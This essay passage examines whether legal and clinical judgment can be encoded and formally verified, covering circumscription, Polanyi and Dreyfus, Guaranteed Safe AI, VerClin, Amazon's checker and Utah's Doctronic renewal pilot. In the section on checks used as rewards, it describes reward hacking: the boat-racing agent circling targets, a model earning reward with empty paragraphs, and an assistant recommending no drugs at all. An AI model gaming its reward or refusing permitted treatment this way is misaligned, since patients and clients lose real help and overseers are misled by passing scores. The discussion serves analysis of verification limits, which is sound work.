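In the 1970s John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, described a related difficulty that he called the qualification problem. A person with a rowing boat can cross a river, unless the oars are missing, or they don't fit the rowlocks, or the boat leaks. However long the list gets, someone can always think of another obstacle. Hart had made a similar claim in 1961, that every legal rule has an implicit "unless" whose contents nobody can list in advance. Schauer replies that a legal system can refuse to create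 new exceptions. A hospital can't do this, because a new drug interaction will harm patients whatever the guideline committee has decided.

McCarthy's solution, called circumscription, was to assume that nothing is abnormal unless the known facts imply it. In simplified form:

boat(*x*) and not abnormal(*x*) → can_cross(*x*)

The program treats as few things as possible as abnormal. If someone adds the fact that the oars are missing, and the program has a rule that this makes a boat abnormal, it withdraws the conclusion that the boat can cross. This solves the inference part of the problem, much as default logic does, because nobody has to prove that every obstacle is absent. But a program with no rule about oars will still conclude that the boat can cross.

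Sending exceptions to a person only partly solves this. A program can refer any case that meets a listed condition, but it will miss the exceptions nobody listed. It can also let the people affected object, which helps if they understand the decision and are able to respond. Many people who received Robodebt letters didn't understand them or couldn't respond. A language model could read each file and look for anything unusual, so it might well notice an obstacle that no rule mentions, but the hospital or agency would then be relying on a judgment that nobody had specified. McCarthy's problem is therefore a reason to doubt that anyone can list every exception, but it leaves open whether a machine can recognise an unlisted one.

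### Skill that experts can't explain

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. Cyclists keep their balance by steering towards the side on which they are falling. In a simple physical model, the curve they need is

1/*r* = *g* tan *θ* / *v*²,

where *r* is the radius of the curve, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *θ* is the angle of lean and *v* is the speed. Few cyclists know this formula, and learning it wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

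The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used similar observations to criticize the AI research of the 1960s and later. In 1986 he and his brother Stuart described how a person becomes an expert. A learner driver follows explicit rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver responds to the whole situation without consulting rules. The brothers argued that when programmers ask experts for their rules, the experts fall back on the ones they learned as beginners, so the resulting program performs like a beginner.

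This was a good argument against building an expert program by interviewing experts. It is much less convincing as evidence of a limit on computers, which now recognise faces by learning from examples. A skill that experts can't explain may also be simple. Polanyi's cyclists follow a short formula that they don't know, and simple formulas have matched or beaten experts at many narrow predictions. In the study of emergency patients, OpenAI's o1 listed the right diagnosis more often than two experienced physicians working from the same records.

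There is also a general reason to doubt that judgment is uncomputable in the strict mathematical sense. If no case file is longer than a million characters and each file has one right answer, then there are finitely many possible files, and a table listing the answer to each would be a program. Nobody could compile this table in practice, but it exists mathematically. Anyone who still thinks the task is uncomputable has to reject one of these assumptions, perhaps because some cases have no right answer or because the file leaves out how the patient looked. Either could be true, but a person working from the same file would have the same difficulty.

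A successful model still doesn't provide an independent standard for checking its answers. Researchers could tell that o1 had done well because they had reference diagnoses and physicians to score its lists. If expert opinion is the only standard and the model disagrees with the experts, its output can't show who is right. Its parameters are exact numbers, but nobody can read them as a list of reasons. Polanyi and Dreyfus therefore give the best support to the claim that some judgment can't be written as rules people can check, but their examples don't prove it, because someone may later find a short description of a skill that experts can't explain.

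### Keeping the law open to argument

The remaining argument would apply even if a perfect encoding were possible. In the introduction to *Research Study on Text-Driven Law* (Diver, Duarte and colleagues, 2023), the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt argues that ambiguity in legal language is a "feature" and not a "bug". Because a text allows more than one reading, people affected by a decision can argue for a different one. An independent court hears both sides, chooses a reading and justifies it. Its decision makes the law more predictable, but only after the parties have argued their case. An encoder chooses a reading before anyone affected can object. Hildebrandt argues that this changes the nature of law, even if the encoder chooses well.

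Hildebrandt also argues that an accurate prediction can't justify a decision. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled against SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare and tax fraud, because the system violated the right to privacy. The court quoted advice from the Dutch Council of State that some algorithms predict the outcomes of lawsuits fairly accurately, but don't base their predictions on the merits of the case, and so can't give a legally sound justification. Language models can now write legal arguments, which weakens this objection. Hildebrandt accepts that judges may have private motives, and holds that what matters is whether they can justify their decisions in law. By that test, a judge could adopt a model's argument if it were legally valid, regardless of how the model produced it.

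The case for keeping law open to interpretation is strongest where the text leaves room for it. Encoding the 730-day test for selling a home removes little of that room, because officials had already fixed the number. Some scholars want more automation to make decisions fairer. The Dutch legal scholar Johan Wolswinkel has argued for a right to algorithmic decision-making as a protection against arbitrary officials. Hildebrandt replies that this confuses discretion with arbitrariness.

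Hildebrandt doesn't reject legal software altogether, but proposes that it include an easy way to object and a competent person to respond, neither of which should depend on the developer's goodwill. If a program's answer is only a first decision, and a court can reject the interpretation behind it, much of the objection to legal software disappears. But the court's ruling must also change the program, which didn't happen when tribunal members rejected Robodebt's averaging.

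A similar argument applies in medicine. Suppose a program could predict perfectly whether a patient with prostate cancer, once fully informed, would choose radiation. The judgment would then be computable, and perhaps even expressible as a short rule, but most people would still want the doctor to ask the patient.

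## What can verification guarantee about an AI lawyer or clinician, and where must it stop?

Some AI researchers want developers to prove that a powerful system is safe before anyone relies on it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general version of this strategy. It argues that testing can reveal failures but can't show that none remain. Testers examined ChatGPT in detail for several months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. The paper compares this with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

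### Three parts of a guarantee

The strategy needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model predicts. If a proof is out of reach, the verifier can give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead.

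The table shows what each part might contain for two assistants, one that files appeals for a client and one that renews metformin.

| | Legal assistant | Clinical assistant |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The court's calendar; how the opponent and the judge will respond | How long a kidney test stays valid; how this patient's kidneys will change |
| Safety specification | Never file late; never weaken the client's position | Never renew below an eGFR of 30; never harm the patient |
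| Verifier | A proof that every filing meets the specification | A proof, or a limit on the probability of harm |

A programmer could write down the first item in each of the top two rows now, but the second is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a ban on harming people requires formal definitions of harm and causation, neither of which is easy to define in general. A specification for an AI lawyer would have a further problem, because almost any legal move weakens the client's position in some respect.

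Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who helped write the paper, had gone further in 2023, calling provably safe systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Part of their argument is that a proof can be extremely hard to find but easy to check. People could therefore have an untrusted AI system write a program and a proof about it, and trust only a small proof checker. Even a superintelligent system couldn't do something that a sound proof had shown to be impossible.

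Finding proofs has since become much easier, as the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed in November 2026. A language model could probably now do most of the proving for a benefits calculator. But someone still has to decide what the calculator should compute, and a better prover doesn't help much with that.

### Can a proof cover the physical world?

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that a proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only if the symbols describe that world accurately. Engineers can describe a computer chip accurately enough for a proof to apply. Nobody has a comparable description of a human body, or the measurements to fill one in for a particular patient. Dickson also doubted that better AI would soon fill this gap, because the missing knowledge has to come from observation as well as reasoning.

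One reply is that a crude model can be useful if it errs on the safe side. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to overestimate the range of possible effects where feasible. A metformin program could assume that kidney function may fall by up to 10 points between tests, and refuse to renew the drug unless the last reading was at least 40. That assumption would then be enough to prove that no patient drops below 30, without a theory of the kidney. But the assumption is false, since an infection or dehydration can damage the kidneys within days. A larger margin would cover more of these patients, but the program would then refuse the drug to many who could safely take it.

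Another reply is that the guarantee can be a probability. This suits medicine, but the probability has to come from data about past patients, so it depends on new patients resembling them. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same criticism of testing. Dickson's objection therefore seems right about whole patients and lawsuits, but it still allows many proofs about narrower things, such as a calendar or a dose.

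Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, committed £59 million to the strategy through a programme called Safeguarded AI. The original plan included specialised AI systems that would write world models and proofs. General-purpose models have since become good at formal mathematics, and the programme has shifted towards tools for writing specifications and checking proofs.

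### Conditions that good advice must meet

A complete specification accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. The rules for a tax form can come close to this once someone has established the facts. A partial specification states only conditions that a right answer must meet, such as "the dose is below the legal maximum" for a prescription. A prescription that fails this check has something wrong with it, but one that passes may still be bad.

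Suppose an assistant drafts 1,000 letters of advice, 100 of which are wrong, and a check catches 40 of those. The remaining 960 letters pass, and 60 of them are still wrong. The check has improved the error rate from one in ten to one in 16, but it would be misleading to call the 960 letters "verified".

Software can already check many conditions of this kind.

| Check | Steps it covers | What it can miss |
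|---|---|---|
| The daily dose is below a ceiling | Inference | Other products containing the same drug; a permitted dose that is wrong for this patient |
| The patient has no listed contraindication | Inference, plus fact classification where a laboratory value settles the question | Old or missing results; diseases that nobody recorded |
| The filing meets the deadline | Inference | The day a document really arrived; a different time limit that applies |
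| The benefit is added up correctly | Inference | False or averaged incomes; whether the claimant qualifies at all |
| The cited case exists | None of the four, since it looks up a fact about the assistant's own text | Whether the case supports the argument, or a later court has overruled it |

None of these checks covers encoding, so someone has to compare the coded rule with its source. They don't cover adequacy either.

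The dose check has to count a drug from every source. An adult should usually take no more than 4,000 mg of acetaminophen (paracetamol) a day. Suppose a patient is prescribed 3,000 mg a day for joint pain and also has a prescription for headache capsules that contain 325 mg each. Six capsules a day add 1,950 mg, which brings the total to 4,950 mg. A program that checks each prescription separately will approve both. A program that adds the prescriptions together will catch the excess, but it will still miss the acetaminophen in a cold remedy bought at a supermarket.

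Deadlines are a better case for proof. *Closing the Loop* cites an American insurer's figure that missed deadlines account for 28% of malpractice claims against lawyers, and works through the German rules for calculating them. A one-month period that starts with an event on 29 January 2027 would end on 29 February, which doesn't exist that year. The rules move the end to 28 February and then, because that is a Sunday, to Monday 1 March. A program can do this correctly for every date. If the event was the arrival of a letter, someone still has to establish that it arrived on the 29th.

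Checking that a cited case exists is easy and worthwhile. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. A search of a legal database would have exposed all the invented cases, but it wouldn't show that a real case held the opposite of what a brief claims.

### What developers have built

*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes VerClin, a system that combines formal checks with language models. Language models translate each guideline into conditions that trigger or exclude it, and turn the patient's conversation into a list of separate claims, each with its supporting words. A conventional program then labels every condition as established, contradicted, both or unknown, and works out which guidelines match.

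In the example given for VerClin, a 52-year-old man with chest tightness has reassuring first heart tests and asks whether he can go home. He has also just taken a 13-hour flight and has a sore calf, which together raise the possibility of a blood clot in the lungs. A model looking for the most likely explanation might mention neither fact. VerClin is meant to match them to a guideline on clots and rank it near the top because a clot would be dangerous, even if unlikely.

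The formal part ends there. Language models acting as different specialists decide whether each matched guideline applies, and GPT-5.2 writes the answer. It has instructions to include the accepted guidance, but no program checks that it did. Fan and colleagues say so clearly and don't claim their proofs cover the final advice.

VerClin also handles missing facts in a questionable way. It counts a guideline as a match if the program has established the trigger but can't determine whether an exclusion applies, so it could allow advice to take metformin for a patient with no recent kidney test. Because the program detects that the fact is missing, a more cautious version could request the test first.

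Fan and colleagues compared VerClin with GPT-5.2 alone and with GPT-5.2 given the five most relevant guideline texts. They ran the comparison on two versions of OpenAI's HealthBench and part of LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark.

| System | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | LLMEval-Med, selected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 40.35 | 46.92 | 85.31 |
| GPT-5.2 with five guideline texts | 45.71 | 69.89 | 90.52 |
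| VerClin | 50.44 | 74.38 | 90.52 |

Most of VerClin's improvement on HealthBench Professional came from giving the model relevant text. The formal machinery and the extra models together added 4.5 points. When Fan and colleagues stopped language models from judging unclear conditions, the score fell by 8.65 points, the largest drop in their tests. Much of VerClin's performance therefore depends on language models classifying facts.

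The results also somewhat overstate the system's performance. The team drew the guideline catalogue from the benchmarks' material and corrected its rules after studying failures on the same benchmarks, before reporting the scores. Fan and colleagues call these scores "fitted benchmark performance". A hospital would want to see results on patients and guidelines that the team did not use to build the system.

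Amazon sells a service of this type, called Automated Reasoning checks. A customer uploads a policy, such as an employer's rules on parental leave, and software translates it into logic. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, language models translate the answer too, and a solver checks whether it follows from the rules. If the models produce conflicting translations, the service can report that the answer is ambiguous.

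Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for its own product. Samuel Bayless and colleagues at Amazon reported in 2025 that their method exceeded 99% soundness when several translations had to agree. High soundness means the system rarely approves an answer that doesn't follow from the rules. It doesn't measure how many valid answers the system fails to approve, so a checker that approved almost nothing could score well. It also doesn't measure whether the policy was encoded correctly.

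*Closing the Loop* makes a more ambitious proposal for law, in which a language model would translate statutes and precedents into a formal language and a small checking program, the kernel, would accept or reject the result. The kernel would prove that answers to calculations such as deadlines follow from the encoded rules, but for open-textured questions it would check only the structure of the argument. Nobody has yet compared the proposal with existing systems.

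For example, US courts consider five factors when deciding whether Congress can regulate an activity because of its effect on trade between states. These include whether the activity is economic and whether its link with trade is too remote. The kernel could confirm that a brief covers all five in the right order and gives a reason for each. A language model would still have to classify growing a crop at home as economic or not. Checking the brief this way could help a junior lawyer who tends to forget a factor, but a lawyer whose brief passes can still lose on all five.

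### When the check becomes the reward

*Closing the Loop* also proposes using the kernel to train the model, so that it produces high-reward translations more often. A translation would earn full reward if it is well formed and passes a set of tests, partial reward if it is well formed but fails some required property, and none otherwise. The paper calls this reward "non-gameable in the relevant sense" because a sound verifier never rewards anything it can't certify.

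That is true only of what the verifier certifies. In the deadline example, two of the properties are that the deadline never comes before the event or before the date calculated without weekends and holidays. A program that adds an extra week to every deadline has both properties, and a client who relied on it would file late. The proposal includes worked examples from legal commentaries, which should catch such a crude mistake. It is much harder to write a test that distinguishes a persuasive discussion of the five trade factors from a feeble one, so a model could earn its reward with five unhelpful paragraphs.

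AI systems have exploited gaps like this for years. In 2016, OpenAI described an agent trained to score points in a boat-racing game. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and scored higher than human players without finishing the race.

A clinical assistant rewarded only for avoiding contraindicated drugs would do best by recommending no drugs. If the developers added a reward for treating patients, it might learn to treat everyone just inside the limits, including a frail patient with an eGFR of 31 who would be better off on something else. The developers could keep adding conditions, but each new specification would still be partial.

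A partial check is safer as a filter than as a reward. In the 1,000-letter example, the check caught 40% of the mistakes. If developers trained the assistant to pass that check, it would learn to avoid those mistakes while still making the other kinds, and it might develop new ones that the check can't detect. The check would reject fewer letters, but developers could infer little from that about how many were still wrong. They should therefore keep some checks out of training and use them only for audits.

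### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has set a boundary of this kind for real patients. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot that lets Doctronic, an AI company, renew prescriptions under an agreement that temporarily relaxes some licensing rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the system to renew 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed them. The system may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

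Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle. The system checks the name against their identity, looks up the latest prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription network, and sends the case to a doctor if the dose or schedule has changed. It then asks about things like side effects, allergies, other drugs and whether the treatment is working. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point.

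Some of these limits are exact. A program can check whether a drug is on the list, and somebody could prove that the system never renews an unlisted drug. Other limits depend on the system's own judgment. It must refer a case to a doctor when "clinical complexity exceeds predetermined safety thresholds" or when the patient's condition suggests complications from the drug. Deciding whether a case is complex takes much of the judgment that the referral is supposed to leave to the doctor.

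Even exact limits can miss their purpose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says the AI won't handle "controlled or addictive substances". But the permitted list includes a headache medicine that contains butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. US federal rules have long exempted this combination medicine from controls, so a program that checks only the federal schedules can allow it.

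Metformin is on the list too. The agreement has the system ask patients whether they have completed the appropriate laboratory tests, but doesn't require it to have access to their medical records. A patient may remember having a blood test without knowing whether the eGFR was 58 or 28. So although the rule about kidney function is easy to encode and prove, the program may not have the number it needs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether to require access to records as a condition of the pilot. It also looked at how much information American clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription, which is a fair comparison. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without clinical interaction with the patient.

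The agreement divides the pilot into three phases. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. They then check 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead says that the company checks only 10% of cases in the second phase. The difference matters because the second phase is the first in which patients can receive a drug before a doctor has reviewed the decision.

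Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and either the first or a second doctor agreed with 97%. When the system declined to renew, doctors thought it was right 69% of the time and too cautious the rest of the time.

For every 100 requests, that means 72 recommended renewals, about two of which neither doctor accepted, and 28 referrals, about nine of them unnecessary. The figures are encouraging, but they come from Doctronic's own doctors. The 97% is also a lenient measure, since a renewal that the first doctor questioned could still count if a second accepted it. And the doctors judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a symptom, they might not have known that anything was missing.

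About three months into the pilot, the state reported no serious safety incidents on its web page. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

Doctors have been less comfortable with the arrangement. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter complaining that they had learned of the agreement only after the fact and calling for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), on the grounds that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That answers the worry about the first phase but not about the later phases, which are the point of the pilot.

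The agreement's original term ran for 12 months from 24 October 2025, with an option to extend. Utah has meanwhile gone further with three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, mentions acne care and physical therapy after childbirth among the uses. An acne treatment plan requires a program to choose a treatment, which leaves much more room for error than continuing one that a clinician has already chosen.

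### What has to cover the rest

Outside the part that a proof covers, safety depends on people finding mistakes and being able to correct them. The most direct method is expert review, which gives stronger evidence as the number of cases grows. If doctors review 250 patients and find no serious error, the true rate is below about 3/250, or 1.2%, with 95% confidence. After 1,250 patients without an error, the limit falls to 0.24%. At that rate, there could still be 240 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error and that later patients resemble the early ones.

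Random checks are good at finding common mistakes but poor at finding rare ones. If the system makes one serious error a month and doctors check 5–10% of renewals, they would take 10 to 20 months on average to find the first one. They would do better to check more of the risky cases, such as patients on blood thinners, and to investigate any renewal followed by a hospital visit. They would still need a small random sample, because nobody can list all the risky cases in advance.

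Appeals find mistakes that reviewers don't know to look for, but only if people realise something has gone wrong. Many people in the Robodebt scheme could see that their debts were false, but a patient whose kidneys are slowly failing usually feels nothing. The right to ask for a doctor in Utah's pilot therefore protects patients less than the right to a tribunal protects people with false debts, so the pilot depends more on audits.

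Liability gives the company a reason to look for mistakes itself. Utah promised not to discipline the doctors named on AI renewals for relying on the system, but left patients free to sue Doctronic. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) reports that the company has a malpractice policy for its AI. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told the programme that it is unclear whether a company will carry the responsibility that a prescribing doctor normally has, since courts have rarely considered the question. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that some experts think the system also needs the FDA's permission, and that Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought it.

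A program should also be able to decline to answer, and a contested term, such as the law-enforcement exception in the EU's AI Act, is a good reason to decline. It is hard to decide how often it should do so. Doctors thought nearly a third of Doctronic's refusals were too cautious, and the company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said it could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well be sensible, but tuning only against unnecessary referrals would create the same incentive as a badly chosen reward. The company would also need to count the patients the system should have referred but didn't.

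### A rule for stopping

The evidence supports different rules for blocking an output and approving one. A program can block a draft by itself if the draft fails a check that a qualified person has approved. It should then pass the case to someone who can make an exception, since precise rules are sometimes wrong, as the old limit on metformin was. A program should approve a decision because of a proof only if the specification is complete for that decision, someone with authority has accepted the encoding, and the facts come from a source reliable for the purpose.

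Under this rule, software could calculate the tax on a house sale once someone had established how long the owner lived there. It couldn't certify that the reasons for the sale were "unforeseen". In Utah, it could block a renewal for a drug that isn't on the list, but no proof could establish that a renewal is "clinically appropriate". Verification has to stop at the first input that rests on somebody's judgment. After that, it can establish only what follows if the judgment is right.

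Critics could reasonably object that this rule protects doctors and lawyers who may be worse than the machine. Formulas and language models have matched or beaten experts at several tasks, and reviewers thought doctors were usually wrong to override alerts about kidney function. Many people also have no expert to consult. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, so a patient whom the system turns away may run out of pills.

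This is a good argument against requiring a human for every decision that proof doesn't cover, but it doesn't extend the proof. A model could be allowed to make unproved decisions if good evidence showed it makes them well, much as regulators approve drugs based on trials. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania who takes roughly this view, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. Bressman doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but thinks it should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

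Agreement with Doctronic's doctors is only a first step towards that evidence. A stronger test would be to randomly assign patients to AI or ordinary renewal, then compare how many missed their drugs, suffered side effects or ended up in hospital. Lawyers could run similar trials for deadlines and benefit claims. They would struggle to test an AI's judgement of whether a seller's circumstances were "unforeseen", because nothing that happened to the seller afterwards would show that the judgement was wrong.
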